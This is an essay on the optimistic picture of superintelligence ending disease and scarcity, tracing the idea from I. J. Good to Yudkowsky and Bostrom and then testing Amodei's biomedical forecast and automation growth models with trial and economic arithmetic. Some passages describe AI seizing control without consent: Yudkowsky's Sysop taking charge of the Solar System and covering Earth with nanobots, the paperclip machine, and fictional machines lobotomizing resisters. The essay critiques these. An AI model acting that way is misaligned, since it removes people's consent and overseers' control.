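# Superhuman AI as Humanity's Problem-Solver, and the Offer of Voluntary Intelligence Enhancement

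## The optimistic picture of life after superintelligence

Some writers expect that machines far more intelligent than people, if benevolent, will end disease and poverty and then offer each person a much longer life and the chance to become more intelligent. Nobody would have to accept. This expectation is older than the AI industry. A British statistician had described most of the first half of this picture by 1962, and others added the offer over the next forty years.

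Leaders of AI companies now describe parts of this optimistic picture. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei (2024), imagined how the world might look if everything went right with powerful AI, but he avoided discussing uploaded minds because they seemed too much like science fiction. In September 2026 he still forecast cures for most diseases within five to ten years, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026). OpenAI's president has talked of death becoming a choice, according to *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (TechSpot, 2026).

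As of early December 2026, no one had built a superintelligence. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which machine progress outruns human understanding. In the same interview, he asked for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. Meta's AI chief also said superintelligence was still on its way, according to *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

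### Terms

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community can do things that no single person can, but it does not qualify either, because it is not a single intellect that someone could have a conversation with.

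An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one. Alignment means that an AI system pursues the aims its makers or users intend, and the word also refers to the work of achieving this. The term "friendly" AI, found in older texts, is narrower because a friendly system has to be good for people in general, while an aligned one might serve a single owner.

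Intelligence enhancement means a lasting increase in a person's own ability to learn, reason or remember, such as from an implant that doubles a healthy person's memory. Treating illness, for example with a drug that slows dementia, does not count. Uploading means scanning a brain and running its processes on a computer so that memory and personality continue. A faithful upload would start with the same intelligence as the person it came from, so uploading is not itself enhancement, although many writers treat it as the route to enhancement.

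### Where the picture came from

In 1959, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design a better machine, people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and could stop working. The passage, reprinted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), ends with two possible outcomes, utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

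Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) laid out the steps. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they build one with that of a baby, and for a small percentage more they reach "the baby Newton". They educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Medicine then makes major advances every month, and human scientists may have to accept a lesser role. Good also expected the end of disease to bring overpopulation and efficient robots to bring unemployment. The machines would need to suggest political and economic remedies for the problems they had created.

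Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, he hoped that specially bred men and women of genius might find a way past it. He saw more intelligent people as a second route to the intelligence explosion, while in later versions of the optimistic picture they are one of the benefits the explosion brings.

The best-known statement of this picture is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, those could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the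 last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that later writers almost always drop that proviso when they quote the passage. Barrat also found a 1998 biographical note in which Good, then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines taking over.

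The argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. A machine might be able to design only a slightly better one, and each further improvement might be harder to find. Good's own dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the earlier article, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. These errors do not refute the mechanism he described, but they are a reason to judge it separately from any particular timetable.

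Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the event its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA helped sponsor, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. He saw four routes to it. Two involved machines or whole networks "waking up". The other two involved enhancing people, either through computer interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhumanly intelligent or through biological improvement of the brain. He had hoped that amplifying human minds would prove clearly safer than building new ones, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite".

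Much of Vinge's paper is grim. He thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all, that confining a superhuman machine was impractical, and that human extinction was one possible result. He then asked what people would request if they could tailor the event to their most extravagant hopes. His answer already contains the whole offer of enhancement: humans would become their own successors, those who remained unaltered would be treated kindly, and lives might last as long as the universe. But a mind of fixed capacity would start to repeat itself within some thousands of years, so on this view anyone who accepts an unlimited life must also accept enhancement. Once a mind has grown enough, it may have little fellow-feeling left for the person it began as.

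### A list of benefits

Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and all kinds of unnecessary suffering. It could give people indefinite lifespans, either by reversing aging or by offering to upload their minds. It could also create opportunities for them to vastly increase their intellectual and emotional capacities, and help them make a world for play, personal growth and each other's company, where they lived closer to their ideals.

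The machine eliminates disease, but it "offers" uploading and "creates opportunities" for greater intellect. This wording implies that people could choose whether to accept the last two, but there is no account of how they would be asked. The list also relies on nanotechnology, and Sanders includes nanobots among the things that OpenAI's chief executive was still only predicting in December 2026.

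Bostrom thought that whether a superintelligence would do any of this depended on the top goal its designers gave it. He argued that a friendly goal would last, because an agent that wants X has no reason to become one that wants Y if it sees that the change would make X less likely. This argument applies only to a mind with a definite, explicit top goal, so he recommended building a superintelligence with one. He doubted that humans have such a goal. The argument also doesn't show how to make the machine friendly in the first place, and by the same reasoning a bad goal would be just as durable.

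He described several ways the project could fail. The creators might build the machine to serve only themselves. Well-meaning programmers might mistakenly build a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He called the subtlest failure a "false utopia", a future that people today might judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. He did not say which things. A false utopia would be harder to recognize in advance as a failure than the paperclip disaster, so people might choose it.

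### A sequence of steps

The idea of friendliness in that paper came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who had tried two years earlier to work out how to design it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) briefly summarizes the aim as, in part, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" means that, on this account, people who prefer to stay as they are may do so.

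Near its end, the work gives an order of events, which Bostrom's list lacks. The sequence begins with what Yudkowsky called a Transition Guide, a friendly AI at or well above the level of the cleverest humans. It assumes a "hard takeoff", a very fast climb from there to superintelligence.

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology by the quickest route. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to crack the protein folding problem could do this through laboratories that already made DNA and proteins to order.
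2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one. The name is the old computing term for a system operator. This single friendly superintelligence would underlie all of human space, much as an operating system underlies the programs on a computer, and would block coercion.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with nanobots, or with whatever smaller machines turn out to be possible.
4. Every living person gets a choice: upload and receive an equal share of the Solar System, stay behind on "Old Earth", or stay for a while and think about it.

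Yudkowsky imagined endless growth in mind, intelligence and strength of personality for those who accept enhancement. He called those who decline "pedestrians", an acquaintance's word for people who keep to human limits and twentieth-century technology when other options exist. In his analogy, pedestrians are slow and get rained on, but they have rights, and nobody may run them over. If enough people wanted to stay, he thought it fair to leave them the Earth. The Sysop would also remain there, he hoped unobtrusively, to prevent any resident from overpowering the others or creating a mind in order to torment it.

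People are asked whether they want to be uploaded only after an AI, the Sysop, has taken charge of the Solar System and covered the planet with its machines, and no answer they give can undo that. Yudkowsky had reasons for wanting a single overseer, chiefly the fear that one of many independent superintelligences would eventually become an aggressor or torturer, but they are reasons for imposing one without people's consent. The few options offered also leave out anyone who would like a better memory and the same body, unless one assumes that the Sysop would grant such requests later.

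Yudkowsky himself gave this scenario little weight as a forecast. He wrote that the AI should decide from the facts whether a Sysop is a good idea, and his case for one would no longer hold if someone showed that separate civilizations could safely coexist. He called parts of the scenario anthropomorphic and concluded that it might all be as wrong as a guess from a million years ago. The scenario is still useful because he made it specific enough to examine, describing who acts, in what order, and when people are asked for their consent.

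### Five claims in one picture

Both texts conflate five claims: that a superintelligence can solve these problems, that it will aim to, that it will ask people before it changes them, that everyone will share in the results, and that the life that follows will be good. Any one of them could be false while the others are true, or at least would be true if the occasion arose.

A machine could mean well, treat everyone fairly, never act on a person without permission, and still lack the ability to cure aging. Good's ceiling would produce roughly this kind of machine, which he described as "merely fantastically useful". An editorial note printed with his 1962 article adds that some scientific problems might be hard enough to hold up even an excellent machine for ages. People would then still have many of their old troubles, even with an excellent adviser.

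It is just as easy to imagine a superintelligence that has the ability to help people but not the aim. It could be capable of curing cancer but care only about proving theorems and leave people alone, since being able to help would not make it want to. In the violent version, the paperclip machine, nobody is left to be asked or to share in the benefits, so the later claims no longer apply. The five claims are therefore logically separate but not equally important in practice. A bad enough failure of aims would ruin the rest of the optimistic picture, while a shortfall in ability would not.

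A superintelligence might change people without asking them, even if its motives were kind. If it improved everyone's memory overnight, equally and without side effects, and everyone woke up pleased, still no one would have agreed to the change. Muehlhauser lists a harsher example from fiction, Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*, in which machines ordered to serve, obey and guard men from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomize those who resist.

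An aligned superintelligence would not necessarily share its benefits widely. A machine that cured its owners, sought their consent at every step, gave them splendid lives and did nothing for anyone else would be doing exactly what its makers intended, so it would be aligned by the usual definition. Bostrom counted this among the main risks. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a statement of Meta's philosophy, Zuckerberg treats who will have access to superintelligence as one of the defining questions of the age.

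Even if a superhuman AI is able and willing to solve humanity's problems, and everyone is asked, agrees and receives a share of the benefits, the result could still be a false utopia. People's minds could also grow as Vinge described, until they feel little for the people who made the choice.

The probability of the whole picture is the product of the probabilities of its five claims, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones hold. If each of those probabilities were 90 percent, the whole picture would have a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a person could be confident of every claim and still doubt the whole picture. Evidence also doesn't support all the claims equally. A new drug from an AI laboratory supports the claim about ability but not the other four.

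## How superhuman research could end disease

Amodei's 2024 essay is a good place to start on the first of the five claims, that a superhuman AI would be able to solve these problems. Most writers who promise an end to disease leave the AI to work out how, but Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before running an AI company, tried to estimate how much faster medical research could go and what would hold it back.

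Amodei's forecast assumes an AI weaker than a superintelligence. He calls it "powerful AI" and defines it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work on a task for days or weeks without help, and able to control laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The forecast covers the five to ten years after such a system first exists, and he thought that could happen as early as 2026.

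### From one discovery a year to ten

Amodei imagines AI doing all of a biologist's work, whereas many people picture it only as a tool for analyzing data that human scientists have collected. This virtual biologist would design experiments, run them with laboratory robots or tell people which ones to run, as a professor directs graduate students, and invent new methods of measurement.

Amodei argues that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. These are often broadly useful techniques for precisely measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, which edits genes at a chosen place. He thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate or more, and that powerful AI would supply the talent. At ten times the present rate, five to ten years would bring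 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

The multiplication works only if the rest of biology speeds up as well. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of all progress and only that half goes ten times faster. Overall progress is then 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), so ten years bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei answers that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. This is easier to believe of laboratory work that uses a new technique than of a trial in which doctors have to watch patients for a year.

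He expects a compressed century to end nearly all disease. Doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infections, cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95 percent or more, cure most genetic disease and prevent Alzheimer's. Some rare cancers might persist, and the damage in people who already have Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. Some infections might also remain because bacteria keep evolving resistance inside hospitals. He says he used no rigorous method to make the list and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

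### Returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine. The answer depends on what else is scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask the same question about intelligence, and to look for what will be scarce once intelligence is plentiful.

He gives three reasons to think that the returns to intelligence are high for major discoveries in biology. First, a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Second, many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. CRISPR, for example, is part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known of its repeated DNA sequences since the 1980s, though not at first what they were for, and it took another 25 years for people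 to realize that the system could be used for general gene editing. Third, the successful projects were often small, or afterthoughts that few people considered promising, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than money.

All three have other possible explanations. A scientist with one famous discovery gets better students and equipment for the next. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity now, but in 1990 it was one bacterial curiosity among thousands, and most of the others have never proved useful. Cheap projects may also seem more successful than they are because people forget the ones that failed. Amodei's reasons make it likely that more intelligence would help a good deal, but the number ten doesn't follow from them, and he presents it as a guess.

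Amodei acknowledges that several things would slow the virtual biologist down. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and human studies take years, or decades if they measure long-term outcomes. Good data are also scarce, even in large datasets. When Amodei collected large amounts of data on proteins, the measurements often left out which cells a protein was in, where in the cell it was, and what stage of its life the cell was in. The body's chemistry is also so interconnected that it is hard to change one part predictably.

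Some discoveries also depend on earlier ones for the tools that make them possible. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, are independent, so AI could pursue hundreds of them at once. This is why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one. More copies of the AI can run more experiments at the same time, but they cannot make a single experiment finish sooner.

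### Thinking time and waiting time

Suppose researchers take ten years to develop a drug, spending four years thinking and designing and six waiting for experiments and trials to finish. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the four years to about two weeks, but the drug would still take a little over six years. Even infinitely fast thought would make the whole process only about 1.7 times as fast.

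Now suppose the AI chooses better drug candidates without thinking any faster, so that 50 percent succeed instead of 10 percent. Developers then need to test an average of two candidates for each approved drug instead of ten. The table combines the two changes, assuming for simplicity that a failed candidate takes as long as a successful one.

| Change | Years per candidate | Candidates per approved drug | Years of work per approved drug |
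|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 6.04 | 10 | about 60 |
| Success rate of 50 percent | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Both | 6.04 | 2 | about 12 |

The better success rate matters more than faster design because trial capacity is scarce. If hospitals can test only 100 new candidates a year, a 10 percent success rate gives ten new drugs a year however quickly AI designs the candidates, and a 50 percent rate gives fifty. Faster design brings each drug forward by about four years, which matters enormously to someone who is already ill, but otherwise it only lengthens the queue for trials. Where hospitals can test many candidates for one disease at the same time, the success rate has less effect on when the first cure arrives than on what it costs and how many patients take ineffective drugs.

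Real success rates are lower than the 10 percent in the example. Trials run in three phases, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the pass rates published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70 percent of drugs pass. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and about 33 percent pass. Phase 3 tests the drug in 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25 to 30 percent pass. At these rates, 6 or 7 percent of the drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

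For 50 percent of candidates to succeed overall, about 79 percent would have to pass each phase. Perfect safety in phase 1 would raise the overall rate to only 8 to 10 percent, because most failures happen in later phases. An AI that designs safer molecules would therefore help much less than one that understands what causes a disease and so picks the right target for the molecule.

Drugs with large effects also take less time to test because their trials need fewer patients. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei thinks trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work, such as the average cancer drug, which adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he argues they could have done so in about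 two. For drugs that work very well, he expects about a year from start to finish.

His forecast thus depends on AI finding treatments with large effects on outcomes that doctors can see soon. The COVID vaccines had large effects, and the disease was so common during the trials that enough unvaccinated people fell ill within months to show the difference. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's could be just as effective and still take many years to test, because the people who take it would not have developed the disease for a long time anyway.

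### A proof needs no patients

Mathematics doesn't have to wait for experiments. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

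Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes one of these checks. A computer worked through all 175,187 files without an error and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This let people be sure that the proof was correct well before they understood it. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers, which was still unfinished at 265 pages two days after the release.

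An AI can try thousands of ideas for a proof, check them on a computer and throw away the bad ones without harming anyone, but a faulty drug may fail only after years, in people who are sick. No one can deduce from the laws of chemistry everything a molecule will do in a human liver, partly because no one has a complete description of a liver. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can do the thinking part of research at the highest level, but it is little evidence that AI can shorten the six years of waiting.

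### AI-designed drugs in patients

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. But some have been tested in patients, and the most interesting results come from rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease stiffens the lungs with scar tissue, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but not reverse it. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose rentosertib's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it.

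*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial in 71 patients. Three groups of 18 took different doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and 17 people took a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug. The trial mainly tested safety. The proportion of patients with at least one side effect or other medical problem was similar in all groups, from 71 percent on placebo to 83 percent on the two larger daily doses. Liver problems and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

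The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6) on placebo. A review article, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, gives about 80 mL as the smallest change that matters to patients.

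These results are promising, but the groups were very small. The difference between the drug and the placebo is about 119 mL, with a 95 percent range from around zero to nearly 250 mL, based on a rough calculation from the two published intervals. The best of three doses also tends to look better than it is, and 12 weeks is a short time to study a disease that lasts for years.

A phase 3 trial should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enroll 320 patients and compare the drug with a placebo over 52 weeks. The first patient took a dose in September 2026, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper on the drug's discovery, reports that the developers went from choosing the target to a candidate ready for final laboratory testing in about 18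 months. This usually takes three to five years, according to the *TechBio* review. AI therefore saved roughly one and a half to three and a half years, and this trial alone will take about three.

Isomorphic Labs was founded by Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In November 2026, the company announced that it had raised $5 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It reported positive results from laboratory work on cancer and immune disease, but said its first drug programs had not yet reached clinical trials.

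The largest effects so far come from zasocitinib, though the case for calling it an AI drug is weaker. It is a pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. Takeda tested it against placebo and apremilast, an older pill, in two phase 3 trials that enrolled 693 and 1,108 adults in 21 countries, according to AJMC (2025). After 16 weeks, 61.3 percent of patients on zasocitinib in one trial and 51.9 percent in the other had improved by at least 90 percent on a standard severity score, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data on $4B psoriasis bet* (2026). The rates were about 16 percent on apremilast and no more than 5 percent on placebo. About a third of patients on zasocitinib in one trial, and a quarter in the other, had completely clear skin.

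Zasocitinib also outperformed a newer competing drug, deucravacitinib. In a trial with 606 participants, more than 35 percent of those on zasocitinib had clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on deucravacitinib, according to ChemXplore's *Takeda's zasocitinib outperforms deucravacitinib in Phase 3 psoriasis head-to-head*.

BioSpace describes zasocitinib as designed with AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds for a target that was already known. Nimbus's head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is not a term he would use. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA is due to decide on it in early 2027, so even a drug that worked very well is expected to take about seven years to get from discovery to an FDA decision.

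Some AI-discovered drugs have failed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles, but the drug got no further than an early trial. The few AI drugs that have reached patients tend to do better than traditional ones in phase 1, but Bilodeau notes that this advantage might not last into later testing. That would make sense if AI became good at designing safe molecules before it became good at understanding disease.

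### Faster trials

Regulators have begun trying to reduce the waiting in clinical trials. In 2026 the FDA started two trials whose results and safety signals reach the agency in real time, and asked for comments on a larger pilot planned for that summer, according to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026). Continuous reporting could remove some of the delay between phases and let regulators notice a dangerous drug sooner, but it cannot shorten the treatment. Patients in the rentosertib trial will still take their pills for 52 weeks, and the investigators first have to find 320 people with an uncommon disease.

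Amodei expects AI to get around such limits gradually. Better cell cultures, animal models or simulations could predict a drug's effects in people, so fewer candidates would fail late. Countries could also set up trial systems with less bureaucracy. A simulation good enough to replace most trials would make medicine more like mathematics, where progress doesn't depend on physical experiments. But researchers would first have to compare its predictions with real patients' outcomes for many drugs and diseases, so the first drugs developed this way would still need ordinary trials.

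### Objections from biologists, and from the other side

Many biologists have doubted that AI can do much for their field. Amodei gives a common version of the objection, "garbage in, garbage out", which holds that AI can analyze data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality. He replies that a virtual biologist would run experiments and invent better instruments, producing its own data. This answers the objection as stated, but speed remains a concern because the new data would come from the same slow cells and animals.

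Biologists can also point out that mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have applied their methods to biology for 30 years, with considerable success but without the transformation that people first hoped for. Amodei cites AlphaFold as proof that AI can sometimes do far better than decades of careful human modeling, though he concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Predicting a protein's shape also suited AI unusually well, because laboratories had spent decades measuring shapes that it could learn from. No comparable collection of data exists for the causes of most diseases.

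He also makes a less-noticed claim that people generally use new medicines once they exist, unlike many other technologies. Even so, a new drug may have to compete with cheap old ones. Drug Discovery News reported the view that the two existing drugs for lung fibrosis would be hard to displace as their patents expired, despite their side effects and limited benefits. Access for people in poor countries is a separate and larger problem.

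Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. They ask why AI should stay only a little above the best human scientists for a decade. A far more capable system might build swarms of laboratory robots or tiny molecular machines, run vastly more experiments, and learn much more from each. Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but he thinks this will affect science less than people imagine, because each further gain in intelligence helps less once other things are scarce. He also suspects the pace he describes is close to the most society can absorb.

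Neither side can settle this from present evidence. It depends on how many biology experiments are necessary, and how many are run only because scientists can't see the answer in data they already have. If most are of the second kind, a superintelligence could go much faster than Amodei expects. The clinical results so far show what takes time today, but they come from systems much weaker than a superintelligence, so they are a poor guide to its limits.

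### The brain

Amodei makes the same forecast for neuroscience, 100 years of progress in five to ten, and expects cures or prevention for most mental illness. He describes four routes: ordinary drug discovery, better tools for measuring and changing the activity of many individual neurons, computational models to work out what goes wrong in conditions such as psychosis, and behavioral treatment, where an AI might act as a coach.

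Unlike the rest of biology, the third route lets researchers experiment on an artificial neural network. They can change one part and see what happens without cutting into an animal's brain. Some of what they learn may also apply to biological brains. Amodei mentions a computational mechanism that researchers discovered in AI systems and others later found in the brains of mice. One shared mechanism is still far from a treatment for schizophrenia, and a model of a healthy circuit may not explain why an illness began.

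Psychiatric treatments are also slow to test, because doctors judge depression largely by what patients report, many patients improve on placebo, and a remission means little if the illness returns within a year. Amodei thinks mind uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but he expects technical and social obstacles to delay it for more than ten years, even with powerful AI.

### Aging

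Aging needs to be considered separately because measuring a change in lifespan takes a lifetime. Amodei's list includes a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years. He notes that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. He also notes that life expectancy roughly doubled in the 20th century, so a compressed 21st century might be expected to double it again. Once people live to 150, he thinks research might extend lifespans faster than people age, so most people alive today could live as long as they want.

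The trend is weak support. Much of the 20th century's gain in life expectancy came from saving children and young adults from infections, which let more people reach old age but didn't slow aging. Amodei accepts that curing diseases and slowing aging are biologically different. He still relies on the trend because he thinks smooth trends in complicated things always have a mixture of causes. That may be true in general, but it leaves open what would cause the next gain.

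The rat results are better evidence because they involve lifespan itself. Researchers can follow a rat from birth to death because it lives for only two or three years. For people, they would need a substitute, such as a chemical marker in the blood that tracks how fast the body is aging. A drug might improve the marker without lengthening life, and ruling that out requires comparing markers with actual deaths. This work is still early. For example, rentosertib reduced several markers associated with aging in cell experiments, but Insilico Medicine states that these findings do not establish it as an anti-aging therapy.

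Trials in old people could give a partial answer much sooner. Suppose 5 percent of untreated 80-year-olds die each year. In a trial with 2,000 people in each group, about 100 of the untreated would die in the first year. A drug that halved the death rate would reduce that to about 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance. That result would still not show whether the effect lasts, or what 50 years of the drug would do to someone who began taking it at 30.

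Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that scientists might succeed in doubling the human lifespan within his five-to-ten-year timeframe and not yet know it. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years. Someone who received a perfect treatment at age 40 in 2035 would not turn 122 until 2117.

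## How automated production could end material scarcity

Most material goods are scarce because people have to make them. Much of the price of a washing machine pays for people's work on the assembly line, in the mine that supplied the metal, and in the factories that built the tools. Post-scarcity is a condition in which ordinary material goods cost so little that everyone can have enough of them. People who expect AI to bring it about think machines will take over all the work of producing goods, including building more machines.

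### Machines that build machines

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that human labor has always complemented machines. A workshop gains little from more sewing machines if no one is free to run them. Dextrous robots under the control of human-level AI would remove that limit. They could extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots, build factories and power plants, and produce chips to train the AI that controls them.

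Growth would then work like compound interest. Suppose the economy's capital (its machines, buildings and computers) produces output worth 50 percent of its own value each year, and the owners reinvest 60 percent of that output in more capital. Capital and output then both grow by 30 percent a year (0.5 × 0.6), so output doubles in about 2.6 years and is nearly 14 times as large after ten. If 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, growth drops to 25 percent and doubling takes about three years, compared with 35 years for an economy that grows by 2 percent a year.

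The yield on capital in this example is close to the present one. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts its model of the US economy with capital worth two and a half years of output, so a year's output equals 40 percent of the capital's value. About 20 percent of output goes into new capital, which makes the capital stock grow by 8 percent a year (0.4 × 0.2), or 3 percent after subtracting the 5 percent that wears out. But today's capital yields that much only with the help of workers, and owners in the example would have to reinvest three times as large a share of output.

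### One free task out of two

The usual reason for doubting such growth is that some tasks will still need people. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but someone has to decide which matrix to invert. How much the remaining human tasks limit growth depends on whether more of something else can make up for them.

Economists write this down as a production function. For an economy with two equally weighted tasks, it is:

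Y = (½ · X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, and X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task that get done. The Greek letter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can take the place of the other. At zero, the tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of the other. With an elasticity of 0.5, the function simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂), which gives these results:

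| Amount of task 1 | Amount of task 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Making the first task free only doubles output, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement in the task. The workers who used to do it could move to the second task. If this doubles the amount of the second task that gets done, output reaches four times its original level and stops there, because no workers are left to move.

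As long as people have to do one essential task, the amount of it they can do limits total output. Better machines bring output closer to that limit without raising it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a similar function and also finds that output has an upper limit, however much capital accumulates. Once machines can do the last task too, the limit disappears and output becomes Y = BK, where K is the amount of capital and B is its yield. This is the compound-interest economy, in which B was 0.5. If machines also do research that makes other machines more productive, B rises and growth speeds up.

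Jones and Tonetti calculate that if tasks accounting for a share s of all spending become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would add about 2 percent to output at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that work done at a computer accounts for a third of the economy. Making all of that work free would raise output by 18 percent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 percent at 0.5. At 0.75, output would more than triple.

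The forecast therefore depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which is hard to measure. Most studies that Jones and Tonetti cite put the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.3 to 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers and related technology fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent even as computing power grew enormously, as happens when a good becomes plentiful and other things can't easily take its place. Some recent evidence points the other way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in a 2026 interview with two economists that renting an H100, a chip used for AI, costs more than it did three years earlier, although much better chips now exist. Better models had made the same chip more useful.

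### What the growth models predict

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future under two assumptions. In one, machines keep improving at the average rate for US business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without any acceleration. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means the model no longer applies.

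Their slow case rests on history. They estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost. To find out which tasks businesses had automated each year, they asked ChatGPT, which they call their "heroic measurement". Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. If ChatGPT's rate of automation is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

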